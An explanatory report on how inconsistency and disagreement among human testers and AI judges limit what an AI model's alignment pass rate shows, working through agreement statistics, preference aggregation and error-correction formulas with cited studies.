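Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, which could be a concern for any test that relies on a small panel. They measured inconsistency by comparing the spread of each person's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with the spread of a random selection of that person's ratings. A high ratio counted as inconsistency. The measure doesn't use repeated ratings of the same case.

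Suppose one annotator rates five privacy prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the prompts range from trivial to serious. Another rates all five at 80 because they all mention personal data. If their ratings elsewhere are equally varied, the first annotator scores as less consistent on this measure, despite possibly having read the prompts more carefully. The annotators with low ratios also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the panel stricter but not necessarily more accurate.

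The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five annotators. Majority verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. So the verdicts on some prompts depend on who is on the panel, whichever half the company removes.

### How the four categories hold up

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistencies are not just inattention, because people who pass attention checks are also inconsistent and because inconsistency varies with the type of content. But people who pass an attention check may still lose interest when scoring a greeting. The three scores for "Hi there!" could come from boredom as easily as from having no attitude toward it, and the two causes need different treatment.

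Another objection is that a better statistical model could handle all of this, for instance by giving each annotator and each item its own error rate. The researchers answer that the four kinds of rating need different treatments, which is true in principle. If a tester misread a reply, asking again will help, but if they have no view on it, asking again will only produce another arbitrary mark. However, the kinds are hard to tell apart. The researchers concede that a tester with no view and a tester with a very unstable constructed preference can give the same scores.

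In a similar earlier study, Abercrombie and colleagues expected repeat agreement to separate subjective texts, on which people have firm but different views, from ambiguous ones, on which they have no firm view. Two experts labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts often disagreed, and their final labels had no detectable relationship with repeat agreement.

A third objection is that inconsistencies average out over many ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistent annotators are more lenient, but that finding depends on the questionable measure of spread. Their reactor prompts are better evidence against the objection. The average harm rating was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other, and adding more raters would not remove a difference caused by the wording.

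They also answer the complaint that checking is expensive. Repeating 5% of the items adds only about $250 to a $5,000 project. However, their suggestion that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge one annotator is optimistic. An annotator whose true repeat agreement is 75% could easily score anywhere between 55% and 95% on 20 repeats. They leave open how common these problems are in real training data and whether the problems make the resulting models worse.

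### Errors and changes of mind

Suppose the tester rejects reply A in March because it seems harsh, and approves it in May. There are at least four possible explanations.

- The tester was tired in March and misjudged the tone, so the March verdict was an error.
- A friend's experience has since persuaded the tester to care more about candour. Both verdicts were correct reports of the tester's values at the time.
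- The tester now believes that they were wrong about candour all along. The March verdict reported what they believed, but they would no longer defend it.
- The tester has never settled how to weigh candour against kindness, and both verdicts are compatible with everything they care about.

Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow legitimate changes in moral views and ignore arbitrary ones, but they found the two hard to separate. Many of their steadier participants relied on fewer details about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or just tired and taking short cuts. Their choices would be the same either way, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons. That would help, although people often can't tell what influenced them.

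The pattern of changes can also help distinguish random error from a change of mind or a passing mood. If a tester makes random errors at a constant rate, about as many approvals should turn into rejections as the reverse. A change of mind should push verdicts mostly in one direction, affect similar messages in similar ways, and persist when the tester judges the messages a third time. A harsher mood could also push verdicts in one direction, but the effect should be temporary.

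People may also judge better with experience. One interviewee in *Data Annotation as Measurement* said that an annotator's "understanding of the construct will change" during the work. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) may show this. Two annotators rated the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. If their views and the size of their errors had stayed the same, they would not have agreed with each other more than with themselves. They may have come to share an understanding of the task, or they may have been more careful the second time. Either way, the later scores are better to use.

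Always preferring the later verdict would be a mistake, though. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) relays the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that people repeating a task can grow careless and lower their standards as they tire. People who repeat a task too soon may instead appear consistent because they remember their first answers. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which consistency fell as the interval grew. Fading memory and changing views would explain that equally well.

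### What happens to the March certificate

In March, the tester approved 184 of the assistant's 200 replies, and the company issued its certificate. Suppose the tester marks the same replies again in May and changes 20 verdicts, so that the two rounds agree on 90% of the replies.

If ten approvals have become rejections and ten rejections have become approvals, the total is still 184 and the assistant passes again. Random error around stable values would explain this well. The company can still say that the tester approves about 92% of the replies, but it has less reason to say which ones, because the tester would now reject ten of the replies it approved in March.

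If all 20 changes are from approval to rejection, the total falls to 164, or 82%, and the assistant fails. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all 20 would go the same way only about once in 500,000 times, so something about the tester or the conditions has probably changed. If the tester was in a bad mood in May, the certificate can stand. If they have come to care more about kindness, the certificate was right when the company issued it but is now out of date. If they have concluded that they were wrong about kindness in March, the certificate was never a good guide to what they would endorse on reflection, though the company could not have known that from the March form. A date on the certificate would deal with the second possibility but not the third.

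Changes in the assistant's favour deserve the same scrutiny. A tester who has spent two months reading the assistant's replies may get used to its bluntness and start approving replies they once rejected. The pass rate would then rise even though the assistant had not improved. To check for this, the company could give the March replies to a new tester who had never used the assistant and shared the first tester's original views, if it could find one.

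## What disagreement between testers means for a pass

If a company has ten people mark the same 200 replies, one tester's moods and lapses have little effect on the result. But the certificate is supposed to mean that the assistant agrees with the tester's values, and with ten testers, "the tester" no longer refers to anyone in particular. When seven approve a reply and three reject it, the assistant cannot agree with all of them.

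A pass could then mean that the assistant satisfies every tester, that it satisfies most of them, or that it would satisfy most of the users they represent. The reason the testers disagree determines which of these claims the verdicts support. The company can ignore the split if the three who rejected the reply misread it, but if they understood it and care about different things, the company has to choose whose priorities to follow.

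### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose Nora and Ivan each mark on a form whether reply A, the candid reply about the brother's wedding, is harmful. Nora says no and Ivan says yes. Their disagreement has at least four possible explanations.

- **A slip.** Ivan skimmed the reply or ticked the wrong box.
- **An ambiguous case.** The woman's message leaves open whether her brother remembers the loans. Nora assumed he has forgotten them, and Ivan assumed he is avoiding the subject.
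- **Different readings of a word.** Nora takes "harmful" to mean likely to leave the woman worse off, while Ivan also counts hurt feelings. They may still agree about what she ought to hear.
- **Different values.** They understand the message and the form in the same way, but Ivan cares more about kindness.

Each explanation predicts that something different would resolve the disagreement. Ivan would probably correct a slip if the company asked him again. One more sentence in the woman's message would settle the ambiguous case, and a definition of "harmful" would settle how to read the word. If Nora and Ivan have different values, none of these changes would make them agree, because both verdicts are already correct.

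In practice, it is hard to separate how testers read a rule from what they value. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that a rule against "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote such language in a lesson. Whoever clarifies the rule has to weigh the importance of the lesson against the offence, and people with different values will decide differently.

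### Why agreement statistics don't separate the sources

Researchers usually summarise disagreement in a single number that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two testers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of testers, even if they haven't all marked the same cases.

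Suppose Nora and Ivan both approve 140 of the 200 replies and both reject 20. Of the remaining 40, Nora alone approves 20 and Ivan alone approves 20. They agree on 160 replies, or 80%. Each approved 80% of the replies, so if they had approved at random at that rate, they would have agreed 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Kappa depends only on the four counts, so it would be 0.375 whether all 40 disputes were slips or all 40 came from a lasting difference over kindness. The company could ignore the disputes if they were slips, but would have to take sides if they came from a lasting difference.

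Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If Nora and Ivan had both approved 80 replies and both rejected 80, the same 40 disputes would give a kappa of 0.6. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) reports an extreme example. It compares two programs that keep controversial questions from reaching a chatbot. The programs agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09. Both let most questions through, so chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement. Of the 1,075 questions that at least one program flagged, both flagged 64.

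High agreement can be just as misleading. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who wanted coders to agree on how violent television programmes were. The coders did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have made.

### Which disagreements survive a second asking

A slip should usually disappear when the same person judges the case again. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this to estimate how much disagreement would remain without slips. It defines a person's primary label as the answer they would give most often if they judged the same case attentively many times, with no memory of their earlier judgements.

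Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each time a person answers it, they independently depart from their primary label with probability p. Two of their answers differ if exactly one departs from that label, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). In one group of disputed online comments, people contradicted themselves on 29.1% of repeats, so p is about 0.18.

Now take a comment from this group that six out of ten annotators call toxic. If q is the share of people whose primary label is "toxic", the expected share of "toxic" answers is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. Setting this equal to 0.6 gives

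q = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) ≈ 0.65

Without the slips, the split moves from 60–40 to about 65–35, so most of the disagreement survives.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a dataset of 1.8 million comments, which included about 100,000 repeated judgements. They imagined a classifier that always gives the majority's answer. By construction it scores 1 against the majority, but it scored 0.73 against individuals' primary labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The best published classifier at the time had scored 0.95 against the majority, which made the task look nearly solved.

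The share of disagreement due to slips varied between tasks. When people rated web pages for adult content, the majority answer matched 79.1% of individual answers before correcting for slips and 79.5% after, so nearly all the disagreement was stable. For ratings of news articles' credibility, the match rose from 49.1% to 62.6%. This second estimate is less reliable because nobody rated an article twice, so the researchers had to infer the slips from patterns across annotators.

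However, a stable answer may come from how a tester reads a word rather than from the tester's values. If Ivan always takes "harmful" to include hurt feelings, he will give the same verdict every time. Repeating the question can remove slips, but it doesn't separate differences in reading from differences in values.

### Safety ratings by different groups

The DICES dataset shows how hard the remaining sources are to separate. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to judge a chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations. Users had written the conversations to provoke unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104 judgements per conversation. A reply counted as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias and similar problems.

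A safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations the expert called the reply unsafe and the majority called it safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. So about 105 replies could pass with the majority but fail with the expert. Experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may apply a broader definition of "unsafe", or they may notice dangers that other people miss, and the counts fit both explanations.

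Groups of raters also differed. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will wait for them to return. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The history of lynching in the United States makes a real difference between the groups plausible. But the groups are small, and among 350 conversations, a few gaps this large would appear by chance.

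Their statistical analysis of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations is stronger evidence. They found that combinations of characteristics mattered, with especially strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. But screening the raters may have hidden some of the disagreement. One warning sign that led the researchers to check a rater's work was unusually frequent disagreement with everyone else, which a sincere dissenter would also show.

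Oesterling and colleagues tried to explain individual ratings by fitting simple rules for each DICES rater that predicted an "unsafe" verdict from features of the conversation, such as whether the chatbot changed the subject. They compared these rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. They misunderstood the task consistently, so asking them to rate the conversations again would not have exposed the error. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about one. The experts considered such replies safe.

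Oesterling and colleagues say the objection to changing the subject comes from an ambiguous policy, but when they compare age groups, they treat a similar objection as a difference in values. In their example, a user argues that the Earth is flat and the chatbot later steers the conversation towards Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The rules show who objects to what, but as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show why. A company could learn more by asking raters separately whether the reply breaks the written policy and whether the policy ought to forbid it. Raters who agree on the first question but disagree on the second have different values.

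A person's group membership is also a poor guide to their verdicts. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Traits had limited room to explain more, because most of the variation was between prompts. Even so, a company can't represent a group by recruiting one tester from it.

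### Why people prefer different replies

Disagreement is also common when testers choose between two replies. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that developers use to train models. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both replies in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. The first release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

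To find out why, the researchers read samples of divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes. These were the most common:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
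| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences and unclear requests influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that annotators' mistakes are not the main cause. This makes it harder to dismiss disagreement as random error. But the researchers inferred the causes from the replies without asking the annotators. If one reply is much longer than the other, the annotators may have split over length, but the record would look the same if one of them had skimmed the longer reply. Three of the researchers also disagreed about some of the reasons when they independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, with kappas of only 0.59 and 0.58.

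A preference for short replies matters to a company that certifies "good advice", even if the preference isn't a moral value, because testers can disagree about whether the same reply is good advice or tediously long.

### Reducing disagreement or preserving it

Kraus and Kroll argue that researchers should design tasks to remove as much accidental disagreement as possible. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and a pilot study to find out where people go wrong. How much disagreement should remain depends on the task. Two people who count how often the name Susan appears in a document should get the same number, so any difference is an error. People who judge whether a remark is sexist draw on their own beliefs and experience, and Kraus and Kroll think researchers should record those differences.

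Kraus and Kroll's case study suggests that careful design leaves a lot of disagreement in place. They took 50 questions that only the stricter of two screening programs had flagged, and asked people whether each one called for a subjective or value-based response. All participants saw a definition, an example and a practice question, and the analysis excluded six who failed an attention check. Agreement among the remaining 80 was still low, with an alpha of only 0.21, partly because the two programs had disagreed about every question chosen. Kraus and Kroll had recorded this disagreement but still had to settle it to choose a program, so they averaged the answers and chose the stricter one because the answers to most questions leaned towards yes.

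Stricter definitions can raise agreement between testers, but they also change what a pass certifies. If the company told its testers that any reply which criticises the user is harmful, Nora and Ivan would agree about reply A, and the pass would certify agreement with whoever wrote the definition. Definitions also don't always raise agreement much. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech barely helped.

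Another way to reduce disagreement is to drop the disputed cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for general tests of ability scored by AI judges, which tend to pick a winner even when people are divided. Gordon and colleagues object because users will meet the disputed cases anyway. Their objection is stronger for an alignment test, which would lose the cases where values conflict. In PluriHarms, people disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range of harm.

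A company can fix its instructions, add missing facts and repeat some questions without hiding anyone's values. It should be more careful with definitions and publish them with the result. It then still has to decide whether the model passes or fails, given the disagreement that remains.

### Three testers and a majority that goes in circles

A majority vote is the obvious way to combine the testers' rankings, and it works well if they differ only in r, the weight they give candour relative to kindness. For any two replies that divide the testers, those with r above some value prefer one reply and those below it prefer the other. With an odd number of testers, the one with the middle r is always in the majority, so the majority's ranking is the same as that tester's.

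This may not hold if testers also care about another quality, such as practical help. Suppose a new reply, D, contains a draft message to the brother.

| | Candour | Kindness | Practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Reply B | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Reply D | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Nora ranks replies by candour, Ivan by kindness and Joyce by practical help. Their rankings are:

- Nora: A, B, D
- Ivan: B, D, A
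- Joyce: D, A, B

Nora and Joyce prefer A to B, Nora and Ivan prefer B to D, and Ivan and Joyce prefer D to A. Majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to D and D to A, although each tester's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

A series of passes can lead to no overall improvement when the testers' majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose the company's current assistant writes replies like A, and the company releases a new version only if most testers prefer it to the current one. A version that writes replies like D passes by two votes to one. Later, a version like B beats D by the same margin, and then a version like A beats B. The company has truthfully certified three improvements, but its assistant is again writing replies like A.

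### What preference learning does with divided testers

Developers often pool many people's choices and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them, which gives each reply one score. When people disagree, their choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything that influences the choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted model then ranks replies by a measure from voting theory called the Borda count, which is the average share of choices a reply wins against the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a model that can give any reply any score.

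The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, apart from the effect of a small penalty on extreme scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reply with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the replies in the same order as their actual win rates.

In the cycle above, each reply wins two thirds of the choices against one rival and one third against the other. Each reply averages one half, so the model gives all three equal scores. It would give the same scores if a single tester found the replies equally good.

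The Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose three testers rank the replies as Nora does (A, B, D) and two rank them as Ivan does (B, D, A).

| | Against A | Against B | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reply B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Reply D | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other replies, but the model scores B highest because everyone prefers B to D. If the company had left out D, A would have come first. B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on which other replies the company included, which has nothing to do with the merits of A and B.

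The system also gives testers who understand it a reason to give verdicts that misreport their values. If the three testers who favour A falsely claim to prefer D to B, B's average falls to 40%, D's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned about people who have a lot at stake. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of the students are wealthy, and each loses 1 point from seeing the information, while each poor student gains 20. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per student. But 80% of the choices favor answers without the information, so the model learns to leave it out.

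The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a choice doesn't show how much the chooser cares. They also show that the learned ranking does match the ranking by average value if the hidden differences act like independent random errors with the same distribution for every reply and meet a mild technical condition. A company that treats disagreement as random error is in effect assuming that these conditions hold.

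They also tested pooled verdicts on a real dataset, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful one. The test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts. A model trained on both sets of choices did so for 25.1%. The annotators had followed different instructions, and the pooled data no longer recorded which instructions lay behind each choice.

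Standard reward models are also not a useful guide to whether people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether smaller gaps between two replies' scores could identify the pairs that strongly divided annotators. The standard models achieved between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. Models that predict a range of scores for each reply did better, at 0.55 to 0.65, but this is still far from reliable.

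### A pass for the majority and a fail for the minority

Suppose the threshold is still 90%, and three of the ten testers believe that people have a duty to attend a relative's wedding or funeral, however serious the quarrel between them. All ten testers approve 150 of the 200 replies and reject another 10. The other 40 replies help users stay away from family events. The three testers reject these replies, and the other seven approve them.

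| Method of counting | Approved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each reply | 190 of 200 (95%) | Pass |
| Each of the seven testers | 190 of 200 (95%) | Pass |
| Each of the three testers | 150 of 200 (75%) | Fail |
| All verdicts pooled | 1,780 of 2,000 (89%) | Fail |

The assistant passes by majority vote but fails by a wide margin for every member of the minority. Nobody has made a mistake, so repeating the test would give the same result. A larger panel with the same mix of views would only make the majority's verdict more certain.

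A small panel also makes the result depend partly on luck. If the company picks three of the ten testers at random, there is an 18% chance that at least two belong to the minority. The assistant would then fail by majority vote, with a score of 75%.

Pooling the verdicts gives the minority influence only in proportion to how many replies they mark. If the three testers each judged a random half of the replies, the expected pooled approval rate would rise to about 91%, and the assistant would pass. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) describes the same problem in scoring models that predict individual annotators, so it also reports a score that gives every annotator equal weight, however many labels they contributed.

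A company could instead decide openly whose verdicts count. In a method called jury learning, a model predicts how individual annotators would judge a case, and the system's operator chooses the mix of people on the jury. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, content moderators who used it chose juries that were more diverse than the full set of annotators, and 14% of decisions about toxic comments changed. The choice of jury still reflects the moderators' values, but other people can see that choice and object to it.

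Predicted verdicts are least reliable for the people whom a majority vote overrules. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models predicting individual annotators' labels make larger errors on annotators who disagree more with the others. The number of labels an annotator provided made no clear difference, so collecting more verdicts from the company's three dissenters might not solve the problem. The company could report the dissenters' 75% beside the majority's 95%, so buyers can judge which group their own users resemble.

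## How errors in judgement limit what a pass rate shows

The ten testers who split over family events all reported their own values correctly, so the company only had to decide whose verdicts to count. But real testers, even those with settled values, sometimes mistakenly approve a reply that conflicts with their values or reject one that fits them. How much this weakens a pass can mostly be worked out with simple arithmetic from how often testers err and whether they err more often in one direction.

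### From true quality to a pass rate

Assume for now that the tester's values settle every case, so that each reply is either acceptable or unacceptable. Write a for the share of the assistant's replies that are truly acceptable, and e for the chance that the tester marks a reply wrongly. The tester approves a reply if it is acceptable and they judge it correctly, or if it is unacceptable and they make a mistake. The expected pass rate p is therefore

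p = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

Suppose 95% of an assistant's replies are acceptable (a = 0.95) and the tester misjudges 10% of both acceptable and unacceptable replies (e = 0.10). Of 200 replies, 190 are acceptable, and the tester approves 171 of them. The tester also mistakenly approves one of the ten unacceptable replies. The total is 172, or 86%, so the assistant fails a test with a threshold of 90%.

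| Truly acceptable | Pass rate if e = 0.05 | Pass rate if e = 0.10 | Pass rate if e = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% | 68% |

Errors pull every pass rate towards 50% and shrink the differences between assistants. At an error rate of 0.20, the pass rates of a flawless assistant and one that gives bad advice a tenth of the time differ by only 6 points.

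The pass mark should allow for the tester's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula for AI judges that converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of replies the judge marks as failures. For the tester with an error rate of 0.10, the formula turns a requirement that 90% of replies be acceptable into a pass mark of 82%, plus some margin for chance. If a company kept its pass mark at 90%, it would in effect require every reply to be acceptable, because the tester would wrongly fail about 10% of them.

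### Estimating the error rate by asking twice

The company can't observe e directly, but it can estimate it from repeat agreement if the tester's errors are independent from one occasion to the next. Two verdicts on the same reply match if both are right or both are wrong:

repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

In the small study where people compared pairs of chat replies twice, three days apart, they repeated 68% of their preferences. Setting the formula equal to 0.68 gives an error rate of 0.20. With testers like these, a flawless system would pass only 80% of cases.

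This estimate is rough because it comes from only 75 repeated pairs. The true repeat agreement could easily be between 57% and 77%, which would put e between about 0.13 and 0.32. The equation has a second solution, e = 0.80, because a tester who is wrong four times out of five is as consistent as one who is right four times out of five. Repeating the questions can't rule out the second solution, so the company has to assume that its tester is right more often than wrong.

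The formula also assumes that the tester is equally likely to err on every case. If the tester instead never errs on 36% of cases and effectively tosses a coin on the other 64%, repeat agreement is again 68%, but the average error rate is 0.32 and a flawless system would pass only 68% of cases. If errors are independent and the tester errs on no case more than half the time, uneven errors always make the average error rate higher than the formula gives.

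### Working backwards from a pass rate

If the company knows e, it can solve the first formula for the share of acceptable replies:

a = (p − e) / (1 − 2e)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their version allows the two kinds of error to have different rates. Write f for the false-fail rate, the share of acceptable replies that the tester rejects, and g for the false-pass rate, the share of unacceptable replies that the tester approves. Then

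a = (p − g) / (1 − f − g)

The advice tester approved 184 of 200 replies, or 92%. If it rejects 5% of good replies (f = 0.05) and approves 20% of bad ones (g = 0.20), the estimated share of good replies is a = (0.92 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 0.72 / 0.75 = 0.96, or 96%, which is higher than the pass rate.

The corrected figure is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant people in East Africa had a positive rapid HIV test. Because the test sometimes gives false positives, the correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of it comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which was measured in a validation study with only 32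 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If two had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been below zero.

If the company assumed that its advice tester wrongly failed 20% of acceptable replies and wrongly passed 20% of unacceptable ones, a pass rate of 92% would imply that 120% of the replies were acceptable. This impossible result is useful because it shows that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Either the tester makes fewer mistakes than the company assumed, or their mistakes are split differently between acceptable and unacceptable replies.

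### What more cases cannot settle

Suppose the company tests another assistant and gets a pass rate of 0.88. From earlier work, it knows only that e lies somewhere between 0.06 and 0.12. The correction gives

if e = 0.06: a = 0.82 / 0.88 = 0.93

if e = 0.12: a = 0.76 / 0.76 = 1.00

The assistant may give bad advice in anywhere from 0% to 7% of its replies. Running a million cases would fix the pass rate at 0.88 but would not narrow this range.

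In statistical terms, the data don't identify a, meaning that different values of a produce the same data. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that this is normal with one annotator, since infinitely many combinations of error rates and true labels lead to the same pattern of verdicts. Ruth and Karim, who held different values but filled in identical forms, represent two such combinations.

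Repeated verdicts help only if their errors are independent. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, drop that assumption and prove that any share of acceptable replies from 0% to 100% then fits the data, however many times each question is repeated. The verdicts can't rule out that the tester responds to acceptable and unacceptable replies in the same way. Assuming that acceptable replies receive at least as many approvals as unacceptable ones doesn't help, because the numbers could still be equal.

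Outside knowledge of the error rates narrows the range. If the company knows that its tester approves at least 95% of acceptable replies and rejects at least 80% of unacceptable ones, the bounds these researchers derive put the true share of acceptable replies behind a 92% pass rate between 90% and 97%. The lower end just meets the company's threshold. If the second figure were 75%, the lower end would fall to 89%, and the company could no longer claim that the assistant meets the standard.

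This knowledge usually comes from a calibration set, a sample of cases with known correct answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, measure an AI judge's errors against human verdicts. In one of their examples, narrowing the 95% confidence interval for the true share to a width of 0.1 takes about 200 calibration cases. They acknowledge treating human judgement as the ground truth and assuming that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disputes.

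A company that doubts its human tester's judgement has no higher authority to check it against. It could have the tester reconsider a sample of replies slowly, with time to discuss them, and treat the new verdicts as correct. This would measure errors caused by haste, but it would miss any bias that survives reflection, because that bias would affect both sets of verdicts.

### Corrections that make things worse

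Even with good calibration data, the correction becomes unreliable as judgement gets worse, because it divides by 1 − f − g, which magnifies any error in the pass rate. At an error rate of 0.20 in both directions, the divisor is 0.6, so the company needs about 2.8 times as many cases to bring the chance variation back down. At 0.40, it needs 25 times as many. If the tester judges by coin toss, the divisor is zero and no number of cases is enough.

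A comparison of two systems can also go wrong because the tester judges one more accurately than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with two language models that answered biology questions. An AI judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other (1 − f − g was 0.38 versus 0.09). On these questions, correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates for just one of them could make the more accurate model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

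The company could make the same mistake when it compares its new, candid assistant with its old, kind one. Suppose 95% of the new assistant's replies are acceptable and 90% of the old one's are. The tester approves 10% of unacceptable replies from either assistant, but dislikes bluntness and so rejects 12% of the new assistant's acceptable replies and only 2% of the old one's. The pass rates are then 84.1% for the new assistant and 89.2% for the old one. If the company measures the tester's errors on the old assistant and applies them to both, the corrected figures are 84.2% and 90.0%. The correction gives the true rate for the old assistant but not for the new one, and it widens the old assistant's false lead from 5.1 points to 5.8.

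### Majority votes and constant bias

Instead of correcting for errors, the company could reduce them by collecting several verdicts on each reply and taking the majority. If each verdict is wrong with probability 0.20, independently of the others, a majority of five is wrong when at least three are:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

A flawless assistant would then pass about 94% of cases instead of 80%. With 11 verdicts, the error rate falls to about 1.2%. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reviews results showing that the error of combined labels shrinks exponentially as annotators are added, at least in a standard model with known error rates.

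Taking the majority of repeated verdicts doesn't reduce a constant bias. If Ruth wrongly rejects the same fifth of acceptable replies every time, the majority of her five verdicts on each of those replies is also wrong. Her repeat agreement is 100%, so the formula based on it gives an error rate of zero.

Most testers probably make both consistent and random errors. Suppose a tester always misjudges the same 10% of replies and misjudges the rest at random one time in nine, for a total error rate of 0.20. If the tester judged every reply twice, the two verdicts would match 82% of the time, and the company would infer an error rate of only about 0.10. Taking the majority of five verdicts on each reply lowers the error rate to 0.11, but more verdicts can't lower it below 0.10.

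Using five different people might help if their biases differ. But if all five dislike bluntness, they are no better than Ruth on this point, and their agreement would make the company more confident in the wrong verdict.

### Failures too rare to appear

A pass rate is weak evidence about rare but serious failures. Suppose the company worries that its assistant may occasionally urge someone to confront a violent relative. It runs 300 relevant cases and the tester finds no such reply. If the true failure rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when r is 1%. So the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

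Doctors use a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. If none of n patients has a given side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

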